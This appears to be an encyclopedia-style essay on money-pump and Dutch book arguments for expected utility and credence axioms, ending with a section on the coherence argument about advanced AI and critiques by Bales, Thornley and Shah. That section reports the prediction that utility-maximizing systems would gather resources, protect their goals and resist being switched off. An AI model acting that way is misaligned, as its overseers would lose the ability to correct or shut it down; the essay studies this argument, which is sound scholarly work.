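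This criticism involves no trades or losses, so it is a natural counterpart to the depragmatized Dutch book. It also seems to involve giving one option two different values. If the candidate gave each contract a value and always preferred the more valuable one, A would have to be worth more than B, B more than C, and C more than A, so A would be worth more than itself.

But he may only compare the contracts in pairs, without giving them values at all, and he gives one answer for each pair, however the dean describes it. Gustafsson's example is a dedicated democrat who prefers whatever the majority prefers. Suppose a third of the people rank the options A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Her preferences therefore form a cycle, but she hasn't miscounted the votes or put two values on anything.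 To accuse her of double valuation, we would have to assume that her comparisons reflect a single value for each option, which is close to assuming transitivity.

A footnote in *Money-Pump Arguments* can be developed into a closer counterpart. Suppose someone will draw a ball that is equally likely to be red, green or blue, and the candidate can choose between two lotteries.

| Ball | Plain lottery | Shuffled lottery |
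|---|---|---|
| Red | A | C, less $40 |
| Green | B | A, less $40 |
| Blue | C | B, less $40 |

If $40 is too little to reverse any of his preferences, he prefers the shuffled lottery's result to the plain lottery's, whichever ball comes up. But both lotteries give him an equal chance of each contract, and the shuffled one leaves him $40 poorer, so he should also prefer the plain lottery. He can rank the same two lotteries in opposite ways, much as the agent in the rain example could value the coin gift at $0.60 or $0.50. This conflict arises only if both ways of comparing the lotteries are sound, and someone who defends cyclic preferences could reject the ball-by-ball comparison.

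### What the payment adds

Levi's criticism also assumes that it is irrational to choose one option while preferring another that is available. Anyone who thinks cyclic preferences can be rational already denies this, because every choice from a cycle leaves a preferred option available. Rabinowicz calls a cycle "benign" if some of its members are worth choosing from the whole set. For instance, the candidate might settle three-way choices by prestige and take A, although he would take C if A were the only alternative. Even if every choice from the three were irrational, his preferences might not be at fault, unless we also assume that rational people never face dilemmas in which every option is wrong.

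A money-pump argument begs the question against someone who defends cyclic preferences if its premise is that nobody should end up with something they like less than another available option. The pump is also unnecessary in that case, because a person with cyclic preferences over three contracts would violate the premise by choosing any one of them, without a series of trades.

Gustafsson's narrower premise avoids this problem. It forbids paying for what one could have kept for free, and people who think cycles can be rational have no reason to reject it. A with $60 less is worse than A in one respect and better in none. Rabinowicz agrees that this option would not be worth choosing even if the cycle were benign. Gustafsson also considers a rule for choosing from cycles that gives the same result. It excludes an option if the agent prefers some alternative both to that option and to everything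 that option beats. A, B and C all pass, but A with $60 less fails because the candidate prefers A both to it and to B, the only contract it beats.

The payment therefore gives the argument a premise both sides can accept. Without it, we can observe only that the candidate always prefers something else, which he already knew.

### Looking ahead

The simple pump works only if the candidate treats each offer as the last. Suppose he knows that the dean will make up to three offers and stop as soon as he refuses one. He can then use backward induction, working out what he would do at the last offer and using that prediction to decide about the earlier ones.

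- At the third offer, he would have B and be $40 down. He prefers A less $60, so he would accept.
- At the second offer, he would have C and be $20 down. Accepting would lead to A less $60, and he prefers what he has, so he would refuse.
- At the first offer, accepting leads to C less $20. He prefers that to A, so he accepts.

He pays $20 for a contract he likes better than the one he had, and the dean makes no further progress.

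Rabinowicz restores the pump by making the dean persistent. If the candidate refuses an offer, the dean repeats it in the next round, and there are always three rounds. The result then depends only on how many times the candidate trades.

| Number of trades | What he ends up with |
|---|---|
| 0 | A |
| 1 | C, less $20 |
| 2 | B, less $40 |
| 3 | A, less $60 |

He prefers each result to the one in the row above, and each additional trade moves him down a row. He will therefore trade in the last round, whatever he has done before. In the second round he can predict this, so trading still means one more trade in total, and he trades. The same reasoning applies in the first round. He ends up paying $60 for the contract he started with, even though he foresaw all of this.

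However, this argument requires the candidate to trust himself too much. To predict what would happen if he refused the first offer, he has to assume that he would choose rationally after that irrational refusal. Someone who has made one mistake might reasonably expect to make another. In 2020, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz published a pump without this weakness, which *Money-Pump Arguments* calls the Upfront Money Pump. The candidate again starts with A, and the dean makes up to three offers.

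| Offer | If he accepts | If he refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $20 to end the meeting | He keeps A and is $20 poorer | The dean offers B |
| Swap A for B | He leaves with B | The dean offers C |
| Swap A for C | He leaves with C | He leaves with A |

If the dean offered C, the candidate would take it. So if the dean offered B, the candidate would take that, because refusing would get him C and he prefers B. When the dean asks for $20, refusing would get the candidate B, and he prefers A less $20. He therefore pays $20 for A, which he could have kept for free by refusing three times.

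Each choice that backward induction recommends here ends the meeting, so the candidate doesn't have to trust himself after a mistake. Suppose he could reach the offer of C without having chosen irrationally. He would then take C, having given up B for something he likes less. That was irrational, so he can't reach the offer of C without a mistake. Now suppose he could reach the offer of B without a mistake. He would accept it, because refusing B would be a mistake. But then he would have given up A less $20 for B, which he likes less. So he can avoid a mistake only by paying at once. If a penny more or less never changes his preferences among the contracts, the dean can add earlier offers until the candidate pays over $1,000,000.

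### Keeping to a plan

Edward McClennen's answer to such pumps is resolute choice. A resolute agent makes a plan and keeps to it, even where she would have chosen differently without it. The candidate could resolve at the start to refuse all three offers, and keep A and his money.

Gustafsson asks how the plan is supposed to hold him when the dean offers C. Only A and C are left at that point, and he prefers C. Gustafsson considers several possibilities:

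- The candidate might choose A against his own preference. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because his preferences are supposed to include everything he cares about.
- The plan might change his preferences, so that he now wants A more than C. But then he escapes by giving up the cycle, which is what the argument says he should do.
- The plan might make him unable to take C, as the ropes kept Odysseus from going to the Sirens. But tying oneself to the mast is an extra option, which the original problem doesn't include. If we add it, we can also make it so expensive that he would rather not use it.
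- He might care about keeping to his plans, or about not being a money pump, and so prefer A to "C after breaking my plan". Gustafsson regards it as irrational to care about these things for their own sake. Once the dean's earlier offers have gone, so have the reasons for the plan.

Most of these replies depend on the assumption that what is rational at any point depends only on what the agent can still bring about. That is plausible, but a resolute chooser denies it. On the pragmatic reading, Gustafsson's answer is also irrelevant. If the candidate keeps to his plan, he loses nothing, and proving that doing so was irrational wouldn't cost him $20. The answer is useful only to someone who wants to show that cyclic preferences are irrational whether or not they lead to losses.

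Arif Ahmed's proposal, self-regulation, leads to the same disagreement. A self-regulating agent avoids, where possible, any option that may lead to a result she wouldn't pick from the full list of results. The candidate wouldn't pick A minus $20 from the full list, so he refuses to pay. Gustafsson objects that, by backward induction, refusing is still irrational, and Ahmed replies that the agent avoids exploitation. Gustafsson rightly considers this irrelevant to whether the cycle is irrational, but avoiding exploitation is what matters on the pragmatic reading.

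Gustafsson does have a pump that works against self-regulation. Suppose the candidate has the plain lottery from the table above. Before the draw, the dean offers to leave him alone for $20. If he refuses, the dean waits for the draw and then offers, for $40, to swap the contract he has drawn for the one he prefers to it. The candidate knows that he will accept, so refusing turns his plain lottery into the shuffled one. He wouldn't pick either the shuffled lottery or the plain lottery less $20 from the full list, because he prefers the plain lottery to both. Self-regulation therefore rules out neither, and he pays the $20.

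### Cyclic preferences or piecemeal decisions

A plan would protect the candidate, which fits Rabinowicz's point that a competent agent is exploitable only if her decision-making is "disunified", with each offer decided separately. The dean profits only if the candidate both has cyclic preferences and decides piecemeal, so we can't tell from the loss alone which of the two is at fault.

Levi compared the candidate's payments to a tax. When the dean makes his first offer, the candidate can't choose to refuse all the offers. He can only choose whether to accept this one and predict what he will do about the rest. He never takes an option that is worse than another open to him, so Levi saw no irrationality. In a passage that Rabinowicz quotes, Levi asked, "Why should we mandate sour grapes?" Changing the candidate's preferences to avoid the tax would be like the fox deciding that the grapes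 were sour.

Rabinowicz replies by changing the example. Suppose the candidate could settle the whole series in advance but never does. He can then refuse everything, just as someone who considers several bets on a counter one by one can. Levi answered that it is always irrational to ignore available options. If Levi is right, the candidate's mistake is deciding piecemeal, and the pump gives nobody a reason to change their preferences. Rabinowicz thinks this demands too much, since almost every choice we make could be part of some larger plan we don't consider.

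Gustafsson blames the candidate's cyclic preferences, which he says would lead the candidate to accept a later offer, so that he can't count on refusing them all. This is true if the candidate can't commit himself, but a candidate who could would keep A without paying, even with the same preferences. The explanation therefore works only if we have already ruled out resolute choice. Rabinowicz's conditional conclusion is safer, and it still gives people who can't commit themselves a practical reason to avoid cyclic preferences if they expect to meet someone like the dean.

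### Completeness

The money pumps discussed so far apply to cyclic preferences. Expected utility theory requires more than acyclic preferences, and the arguments for its other requirements are not equally strong.

Completeness is the hardest requirement to defend, because someone who can't rank an apple against an orange hasn't made two judgments that could conflict. Suppose she prefers more money to less, but adding or subtracting a few cents still leaves her unable to rank the two. If she swaps her apple for an orange and then pays a cent to swap back, she ends up with the apple she started with and one cent less. But she was free to refuse each swap, so no one can rely on her to pay.

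*Money-Pump Arguments* tries to close this gap by arguing that she should refuse the first swap as a precaution. Gustafsson assumes that if a sequence of choices is irrational, but the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational. The second swap, of the orange for the apple less a cent, isn't irrational, since she doesn't prefer either to the other. So the first swap, in which she gives up the apple, must be. He also assumes that whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the agent actually does later. It follows that giving up the apple is irrational even if she then keeps the orange.

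The precaution protects her from this pump but exposes her to another:

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 1 cent to end the offers | Apple, less 1 cent | She hears the next offer |
| Pay 2 cents to end the offers | Apple, less 2 cents | She hears the next offer |
| Swap the apple for an orange | Orange | She hears the next offer |
| Swap the apple for an orange and pay 1 cent | Orange, less 1 cent | Apple |

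She might choose either way at the last offer. If she turns down the free orange, she therefore risks ending up with the orange less a cent, so under the precaution she takes the free orange. When she is asked for 2 cents, she is therefore choosing between the apple less 2 cents and the orange, and she might again choose either. If she refuses to pay 1 cent, she risks paying 2, so she pays 1 cent for the apple she could have kept.

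She can avoid the loss by following a rule never to take something worse than what she has already turned down. Once she has refused to pay 1 cent for the apple, she won't pay 2 cents for it, and once she has refused the free orange, she won't pay for one. She ends up with an apple or an orange and all her money. Unlike the resolute candidate, she never acts against a preference, because the rule only settles choices between things she can't rank.

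Gustafsson discusses a similar policy, which he calls the Conservative Approach, of keeping to your plan as long as you don't prefer to depart from it. He accepts that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required this, but he denies that it does, because the reason for the plan no longer applies once the earlier offers have gone. But an agent can reliably follow a policy that rationality doesn't require. If she knows she will follow it, she is certain she would never pay the 2 cents, yet under Gustafsson's precaution she would still pay 1 cent to avoid the risk. That seems stranger than following the policy. On the pragmatic reading, then, someone with such a policy doesn't need to change it.

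This affects his defense of the other axioms. The argument against cycles doesn't assume completeness, but the argument for transitivity does. Transitivity also rules out some preferences that contain no cycle, such as those of a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but prefers three to one. If she cares only about taste, she is indifferent between neighboring cups. Gustafsson gets a cycle from her with three lotteries on the color of a ball. For red, green and blue, they give her

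- three lumps, one and two
- one lump, two and three
- two lumps, three and one.

Each lottery gives her a cup she likes better than the next lottery in the list does for one color, and a cup she likes equally well for each of the other two. The last lottery has the same advantage over the first. If she prefers one lottery to another whenever it has this advantage, her preferences among the three form a cycle, and the upfront pump works on her.

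### Independence

Suppose a man prefers $1 million for certain to a coin toss for $3 million. He also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because he might get nothing either way. Mixing each option in the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing produces the second pair, and independence requires his preference to stay the same after such mixing.

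In Gustafsson's pump for such preferences, the man has a ticket that gives him the coin toss if a die lands on 1 to 4, and nothing if it lands on 5 or 6. Before the roll, an exploiter offers to leave him alone for $100. If the man refuses and the die lands on 1 to 4, the exploiter will offer him $1 million in exchange for the coin toss. The man knows he would accept, so refusing to pay leaves him with a two-in-three chance of $1 million. He would rather pay $100 and keep his ticket, so he pays, although he could have kept the ticket for nothing by refusing both offers.

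This pump needs no assumption about completeness, and it forces each step. But keeping to a plan is more attractive here than it was for the candidate, since the man only has to keep the coin toss he wanted all along. The inconsistent-valuation reading also has some support, since before the roll he would rather keep the coin toss if the die lands on 1 to 4, and after such a roll he would rather exchange it. His circumstances have changed, though. Before the roll he might have ended up with nothing whatever he planned, and afterwards he can be sure of a million. Defenders and critics of independence disagree about whether this justifies his change of mind, and the fact that he loses $100 doesn't settle their disagreement.

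The pump also works only against people who reverse their preference. Expected utility theory needs a stronger version of independence, which also rules out preferring the certain million to the coin toss but becoming indifferent, or unable to compare them, once we add the chance of nothing. To extend his argument to these cases, Gustafsson relies on completeness and transitivity, so the doubts about gaps also apply to his argument for the stronger version.

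### Continuity

Suppose someone prefers two candy bars to one and one candy bar to sudden death, but wouldn't accept any chance of death to get the second bar. Her preferences violate continuity, which requires her to accept the risk if the chance of death is small enough.

If she holds a lottery that will almost certainly give her two candy bars but might kill her, she will pay a fixed sum, say a dollar, to have the two bars without the risk. She will pay it whether the risk is one in a million or one in a trillion. The exploiter can make the risk as small as he likes, so he gives her almost nothing in return. But at every stage she gets rid of a real risk of the outcome she most wants to avoid, so she hasn't paid for what she could have kept for free.

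Gustafsson accepts that this is only "almost" a money pump. He replaces his rule against paying for nothing with a rule against paying a fixed amount for a result that is arbitrarily likely to be the one you would have had anyway. He admits that this rule may be less plausible than the original, but he still finds it compelling. An opponent can say that death is infinitely worse for her than losing a candy bar. Gustafsson answers that she should then pay any finite sum to reduce her risk of death by any amount, which seems fanatical. But he concedes in a footnote that infinite differences in preference may justify such fanaticism.

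Another footnote describes a rule of choice that violates continuity but doesn't expose an agent who follows it to a sure loss from a money pump. The rule ranks prospects by their chances of the worst outcome, and uses the next-worst outcome only if those chances are equal. An agent who follows it satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence. She can't be faulted for a certain loss on the pragmatic reading, or for a double valuation on a depragmatized reading, since she ranks every pair of prospects in one way. However, her preferences can't be represented by a utility function that assigns each outcome a single real number and always favors the prospect with the higher average.

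## Sure losses spread over time or across people

The candidate in the dean's office kept the same preferences throughout, but a sensible person changes her credences whenever she learns something relevant. A bookie who trades with her before and after such a change can sometimes guarantee himself a profit, and so can a bookie who trades with two people who disagree. In some of these cases nobody seems irrational, so they are a good test of whether exploitability implies irrationality.

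### A plan not to conditionalize

The usual rule for changing credences is conditionalization. An agent's credence in A given E is her credence in "A and E" divided by her credence in E. Under conditionalization, if she learns E and nothing stronger, her new credence in A should equal her old credence in A given E.

Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 that there will be sausages for dinner and 0.45 that there will be sausages and red wine. Her credence in red wine given sausages is 0.45/0.5, or 0.9. By conditionalization, she should have credence 0.9 in red wine if she learns only that there will be sausages. But she plans to have credence 0.7 instead. A bookie who knows her plan can offer her three trades:

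1. Before she hears about the menu, she pays $0.90 for a ticket that pays $1 if there is red wine. If there are no sausages, the bookie cancels the ticket and refunds her money.
2. At the same time, she pays $0.05 for a ticket that pays $0.10 if there are sausages.
3. If she learns that there will be sausages, she sells the wine ticket back to the bookie for $0.70.

| | Sausages | No sausages |
|---|---|---|
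| Wine ticket | −$0.90 + $0.70 = −$0.20 | $0 |
| Sausage ticket | −$0.05 + $0.10 = +$0.05 | −$0.05 |
| Total | −$0.15 | −$0.05 |

Each trade is fair by the credences she has when she makes it. The color of the wine doesn't affect her loss, because she never holds the wine ticket long enough to collect on it. If the bookie doubles the size of the sausage ticket, she loses $0.10 in either case, which is the gap between 0.9 and 0.7 times her credence in sausages. If she planned to have a credence above 0.9, he would reverse the two wine trades but still sell her a sausage ticket, small enough that winning it wouldn't cover her loss on the wine.

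Philosophers call such a scheme a Dutch strategy. David Lewis devised the Dutch strategy argument for conditionalization, and Skyrms showed that agents who conditionalize avoid such strategies. Lewis's argument, like the dean's scheme, assumes that the agent decides about each offer separately. Isaac Levi objected that a sophisticated agent would foresee the loss and turn down the first trades.

The bookie also needs to know the plan. Vineberg reports Bas van Fraassen's point that no strategy guarantees a profit from an agent who ends up with a credence other than 0.9 without having planned to. If she settles on 0.7 on a whim, the bookie can't tell whether to start by selling her the wine ticket or by buying it from her. She is exploitable only if she has the plan, even though following a whim seems no more reasonable.

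An agent can also be exploitable because she conditionalizes. J. Dmitri Gallow showed in 2019 that this can happen when the things she might learn overlap. Suppose she thinks that three horses, Arrow, Bolt and Comet, are equally likely to have won a race. A friend who knows the result will tell her either that Arrow lost or that Comet lost, and if both lost he is equally likely to name either. Whichever horse he names, conditionalizing on its loss raises her credence in Bolt from 1/3 to 1/2. A bookie can therefore buy a ticket from her that pays $6 if Bolt won for $2 before the friend speaks, and sell it back for $3 afterwards.

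A defender can say that she should conditionalize on what her friend said, not just on the fact that the horse lost. Her credence in Bolt then stays at 1/3, and the two things he might say don't overlap. Vineberg thinks it plausible that Lewis required ideally rational agents to have evidence whose possibilities don't overlap in this way. She adds that even if Lewis was right, it is unclear what the argument shows about people whose possible evidence does overlap.

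### Exploitable couples

Christensen objected to arguments of this kind in "Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs" (1991), partly by comparing one person at two times with two people at one time. Suppose a husband and wife share a bank account. She has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, and he has the reverse. A bookie sells her a $1 ticket on rain for $0.60 and sells him a $1 ticket on no rain for $0.60. Together they have bought the same two tickets as the agent in the rain example, and their account ends up $0.20 lower whether or not it rains.

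Each spouse has coherent credences, and people can reasonably disagree about the weather. The couple's loss shows that their beliefs conflict, but nothing requires two people's beliefs to agree. Christensen thought that one person's beliefs at different times needn't agree either. A person can reasonably believe something today and disbelieve it tomorrow, so a loss that depends on bets made on both days needn't reveal a fault.

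His main example is van Fraassen's Reflection principle, which philosophers have also defended with a Dutch strategy. It says that your credence in A, given that your credence in A at some future time will be *r*, should be *r*. For example, if you are certain that tomorrow you will have credence 0.8 in rain, you should have credence 0.8 now.

Christensen imagines a drug called LSQ that gives people credence 0.99 that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you are certain that you are about to take it, Reflection requires you to be almost sure already that you can fly. Keeping your credence at, say, 0.01 is much more sensible. But then a bookie can pay you $0.01 for a ticket that pays $1 if you can fly, and sell it back to you for $0.99 once the drug has taken effect. You lose $0.98 whether or not you can fly. A couple with a joint account can lose money in much the same way if their credences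 differ.

Christopher Hitchcock tried to explain away some of these cases by arguing that the bookie has to know more than the agent does. In William Talbott's example, someone who has just eaten spaghetti expects to have forgotten it in a year. Her credence that she ate spaghetti on this date will then be 0.1, because she has it about one night in ten. A bookie can sell her a ticket today for $0.99 that pays out if she ate spaghetti, and buy it back next year for $0.10. If she had eaten something else, he would have had to start by buying the ticket. To know which trade to offer next year, he needs a record of what she ate, which she has forgotten, so she can't be exploited in this way by a bookie who knows no more than she does.

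This doesn't help with LSQ. As Vineberg points out, the drug leaves the agent's memory intact, so the bookie needs no information that she lacks. She can be exploited even though her present credences are reasonable.

### Is the plan at fault?

Skyrms and Armendt reply that the dinner argument is about a conflict in what the agent holds at one time, not a difference between her earlier and later beliefs. In passages that Christensen quotes in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, Skyrms says that coherence applies to an "epistemic strategy", which includes both the agent's present credences and her present rule for revising them. Armendt says the target is her commitment to a rule that conflicts with conditionalization. She has that commitment at the same time as her credence of 0.9 in red wine given sausages, so the comparison with a married couple fails.

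Both also think the conflict lies in how the agent values bets. According to Skyrms, having a rule for revising her beliefs when she learns something amounts to having a betting quotient for bets that depend on what she learns. Her plan then makes the wine ticket worth $0.70 to her now, although her conditional credence makes it worth $0.90. This would be another case of Armendt's divided-mind inconsistency.

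Christensen answers that she can have the plan without valuing the ticket at $0.70. He imagines that if he heard a friend was trying to quit smoking, he would become confident that the friend would succeed. He could know this about himself and still refuse now to bet on a friend's success, even with a bet that applied only if the friend tried to quit.

Armendt could say that this is only a disposition, not a commitment. But someone can also be committed to a rule she thinks is unreasonable. In an example from Maher, a superior being offers a man eternal bliss if he comes to believe that pigs can fly. The man may decide to take a drug that gives him the belief, but he has no reason to bet on flying pigs beforehand, because he doesn't expect the belief to be reasonable.

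Christensen thinks a plan more plausibly conflicts with an agent's present credences if she endorses the beliefs it would produce. Suppose the agent in the dinner example thinks that 0.7 is the reasonable credence in red wine if she learns only that there will be sausages. Christensen finds it plausible that this attitude justifies selling the wine ticket now for $0.70, with the sale still to be called off if there are no sausages. But her present credences justify buying the same ticket for $0.90. The bookie can therefore make all three trades at once, without waiting for her to hear about the menu.

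This turns the Dutch strategy into an ordinary Dutch book, which Christensen considers an improvement. The loss no longer depends on her finding out about the sausages, and we can't dismiss it as the result of a change of mind. He still has doubts about the argument, because a rule for changing beliefs isn't itself a belief, so it is a stretch to call the rule inconsistent with her credences. He also isn't sure what this kind of endorsement involves.

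To avoid these problems, he considers replacing the endorsement with a belief about the rule. It wouldn't be enough for her to trust the rule as a whole. In his example, a poker guide gives a 5% chance of completing a straight for two equally common types of hand, but the true chances are 2.5% and 7.5%. Someone who knows about both misprints and is told only that the guide gives 5% for her next hand should have credence 0.05. So she can trust the guide's figure without endorsing either entry.

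She needs a belief about each entry. In the dinner example, her credence in red wine would have to be 0.7 given that she learns only of the sausages and that her rule then prescribes 0.7. If she will learn of the sausages exactly when there are some, and will learn nothing else, this conflicts with her credence of 0.9 in red wine given sausages. Both are present credences, as in the original Dutch book argument. Christensen admits that this depends on an idealized assumption about what she will learn, and that ordinary people rarely have such detailed beliefs about how they revise their opinions.

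### Incoherence and self-doubt

Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, rejects the comparison between a person's past and future selves and a married couple, because people have to make inferences and carry out plans over time, so their earlier and later beliefs should fit together better than those of two strangers. Briggs therefore keeps the Dutch book argument for conditionalization but rejects the one for Reflection. A sure loss shows that an agent who plans not to conditionalize is incoherent, but it shows that an agent who violates Reflection has what Briggs calls self-doubt, meaning that she suspects herself of incoherence.

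The difference is easiest to see with full beliefs. If someone believes both that it will rain and that it won't, one of those beliefs must be false. But if she only believes that she has those two beliefs, she might be right, and may have good evidence for it.

Briggs proposes a test for telling the two apart when beliefs come in degrees. We keep the bets the same and suppose the agent's beliefs were different. In the rain example, the two tickets bought for $0.60 each would still lose $0.20 in total. But suppose an agent with coherent credences has credence 0.1 that her credences in rain and no rain add up to more than 1. She will pay $0.10 for a ticket that pays $1 if they do. The ticket is certain to lose given her actual credences, but it would have won if they had been incoherent in this way, so her loss reveals self-doubt.

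The test works in a similar way over time. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that her drink contains LSQ. The bookie can use the dinner strategy again, with the drug in place of the sausages:

- She sells him for $0.01 a $1 ticket on her being able to fly, which he cancels if the drug doesn't take effect.
- She pays $0.49 for a ticket that pays $0.98 if the drug takes effect.
- If it does, she buys the flying ticket back for $0.99.

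She loses $0.49 either way. But if the drink is harmless, she never makes the last trade, and the first two would have earned her money if the drug had worked and she couldn't fly. Her beliefs never become incoherent, though she suspected, with good reason, that they would.

Briggs gets a different result for the dinner example by assuming that the agent can't be mistaken about her evidence, and so considering only situations in which what she learned about the menu is true. In those situations, her trades lose money whatever she believes.

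Briggs also explains that an agent should follow Reflection, and so defer to her future credences, if she is certain that she will conditionalize on true evidence. Otherwise, she should correct for the mistakes she expects to make. In another example from Maher, you are 90% sure that a magician knows how a fair coin landed, and you know that you will fully believe whatever he says. Reflection requires your credence in heads, conditional on your becoming certain of heads, to be 1. But he has a 10% chance of guessing, and a guess has a 50% chance of being wrong, so your conditional credence should be 0.95.

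Mahtani objected in *Diachronic Dutch Books* that Briggs's test counts some cases of mere self-doubt as incoherence. Mahtani later proposed testing for loss under every interpretation. The argument for Reflection fails this test, but it remains open whether there is a good argument for conditionalization. Vineberg reports Joel Pust's reply that, on a more plausible account of logical form, Mahtani's test would count violations of Reflection as incoherent too.

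*Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* offers another explanation, that van Fraassen's argument relies on assumptions of infallibility. Without them, an agent who violates Reflection isn't exposed to a sure loss as long as she conditionalizes and her credences obey the probability axioms. An agent who updates by any other rule is still exposed. If this is right, the bookie's trades against someone who expects to take LSQ depend on her failure to conditionalize later, not on her present distrust of her future beliefs.

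### Which losses count

On the pragmatic reading, all these losses are costs. The married couple's bank balance drops by $0.20, the same amount the agent loses in the rain example, even though two people made the bets. They could avoid the loss without either of them changing any credences, by letting one of them do all the betting or by agreeing to trade at $0.50.

The agent who is about to take LSQ could avoid her loss by becoming almost certain now that she can fly. The bookie would then have no difference in price to exploit, but she might act on her belief and jump off a roof. Refusing to bet until the drug wears off would be much safer. This is good practical advice, but it treats her loss like one that comes from a badly chosen plan. If exposure to a sure loss were enough to make credences irrational, hers would be irrational too.

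Simon Huttegger accepts part of this conclusion. As Vineberg explains, he regards Reflection as an ideal of consistency, but thinks it can be rational to depart from it in bad circumstances. Vineberg suggests that if credences are supposed to guide action, any credences that lead to a sure loss are to some extent defective as guides. That may be true of the agent's credences before and after taking LSQ, taken together, but it doesn't show that she should now be more confident that she can fly, because the later credence is the one that would mislead her.

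An operationalist has no reason to expect the measurements in these cases to agree. He measures two people when he asks the couple for their prices, and he measures one person twice when he asks before and after she takes the drug. A working thermometer can likewise give different readings before and after a patient develops a fever.

The inconsistent-valuation reading applies only if one person gives the same thing two values at the same time. The couple don't do this, and neither does someone who expects a drug to change her mind. The agent in the dinner example does it if her plan already affects what she would pay for the wine ticket, but Christensen's examples show that a plan need not have this effect.

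Defenders of the belief-consistency reading have to say which beliefs ought to fit together before they can treat a loss as evidence of a fault. In Christensen's version of the dinner example, it is clear which beliefs these are. The agent's present credence in red wine given sausages is 0.9, but she also thinks 0.7 would be the reasonable credence if she learned only that there were sausages. These opinions seem to conflict whether or not she cares about money, and we can see the conflict without calculating how much a bookie could win from her.

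## From exploitation to predictions about capable AI

Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI have used Dutch book and money-pump arguments to predict how AI systems will behave, including systems that don't exist yet. Predicting behavior is different from criticizing it. Even if the candidate in the dean's office ought not to have cyclic preferences, he might keep them.

### The argument of Omohundro and Yudkowsky

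The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro started this line of thought in two papers of 2007 and 2008. He argued that a system's preferences can be represented by expected utility unless it has vulnerabilities "which cause it to lose resources without benefit", a passage quoted by Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for more than two decades, developed the argument in 2015 and 2019. In outline, it runs:

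1. An agent that doesn't act as if it were maximizing expected utility will sometimes give up something it values and get nothing for it.
2. A sufficiently capable AI system won't do that.
3. So a sufficiently capable AI system will act as if it were maximizing expected utility.

As in a representation theorem, the words "as if" leave open what goes on inside the system.

Omohundro supported the second step by arguing that an AI system is software, so if it could rewrite itself, it would have both a reason and the means to remove a weakness that wasted its resources. A later version of the argument is that if we could see that a system much smarter than us was open to a money pump, the system could presumably see this too, and would already have dealt with the problem.

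People who accept the conclusion often also expect a system that maximizes expected utility to gather resources, protect its goals from change and resist being switched off, because these things help with almost any goal. Much of the worry about advanced AI can therefore seem to follow from a few trades like the dean's.

The philosopher Adam Bales has examined the argument in detail. He divides it into three premises and rejects all of them:

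- Exploitability: for each axiom of expected utility theory, a money pump or similar scheme can exploit agents who violate it.
- Avoidance: highly capable AI systems won't be exploitable.
- Informativeness: knowing that a system acts as if it were maximizing expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

### What the theorems prove

Bales rejects exploitability because nobody has found a true money pump for continuity. He suggests that a defender could drop that axiom or keep it as a simplifying assumption.

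Writers on AI safety often appeal to "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that any agent who can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to choose something worse than another available option. Thornley argues more broadly that no such theorem exists, and that the theorems they cite prove other things.

| Theorem | What it proves | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Preferences that obey the four axioms can be represented by expected utility | It doesn't mention losses |
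| Savage | The same for another set of axioms, with probabilities derived from preferences | It doesn't mention losses |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that obey certain axioms behave like probabilities | It doesn't mention losses or preferences |
| Dutch book theorem | Incoherent credences allow a set of bets that must lose | It puts no constraint on preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

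The complete class theorem comes closest. It concerns policies, which specify what to do after each possible observation. A policy is dominated if another does better in some circumstances and worse in none. Suppose a system loses 1 unit of value by carrying an umbrella and 3 by getting wet. A forecast is right 80% of the time on both rainy and dry days.

| Policy | Average cost if it rains | Average cost if it stays dry |
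|---|---|---|
| Always carry the umbrella | 1 | 1 |
| Never carry it | 3 | 0 |
| Carry it if the forecast is rain | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Carry it if the forecast is dry | 2.6 | 0.8 |

Doing the opposite of what the forecast suggests is worse than following it whether or not it rains, so it isn't the best policy for any credence in rain. Each of the other policies is best for some credence. Never carrying the umbrella is best if the system's credence in rain before it hears the forecast is below 1/9, always carrying it is best above 2/3, and following the forecast is best in between.

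But in the example, a wet coat and a heavy bag were measured on one scale from the start. A system that couldn't rank the two would have no such numbers, and the theorem wouldn't apply to it. Thornley makes the same criticism of Omohundro, who overlooked completeness and so treated preferences without cycles as if they ranked every option.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Thornley with a small theorem that derives a constraint on preferences from the absence of money pumps. The theorem assumes that for any two situations, there is an amount of money a system would pay to move from one to the other, with a negative amount meaning that someone would have to pay the system. If the system would pay $2 to swap an apple for a banana and $1 to swap the banana for a cherry, it must demand at least $3 to swap the cherry for an apple, because otherwise it would lose money by going around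 the circle.

Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it only rules out cycles, which is much less than expected utility theory requires. Shah agreed, and said he had built completeness into the set-up by assuming there was a price for every swap. He thought nobody should expect an English summary of a theorem to list every assumption. By the end of the exchange, they disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake. The search for such results has continued. The AI Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments* page lists a later post by John Wentworth and David Lorell, "A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem".

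Thornley also points out that philosophers such as Gustafsson use money pumps to argue that rationality requires agents to satisfy an axiom, whereas writers on AI safety use them to argue that advanced systems will satisfy it. Even if Gustafsson is right that rationality doesn't require an agent to avoid options worse than those it has already turned down, an AI system with gaps in its preferences could still follow that policy and escape the money pumps for completeness.

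### Whether capable systems would avoid exploitation

The case for avoidance starts from how much effort goes into making AI systems capable. Developers work to improve them, buyers favor those that perform well, and AI systems increasingly help build their successors. If being exploitable makes a system less capable, this effort should tend to make systems less exploitable.

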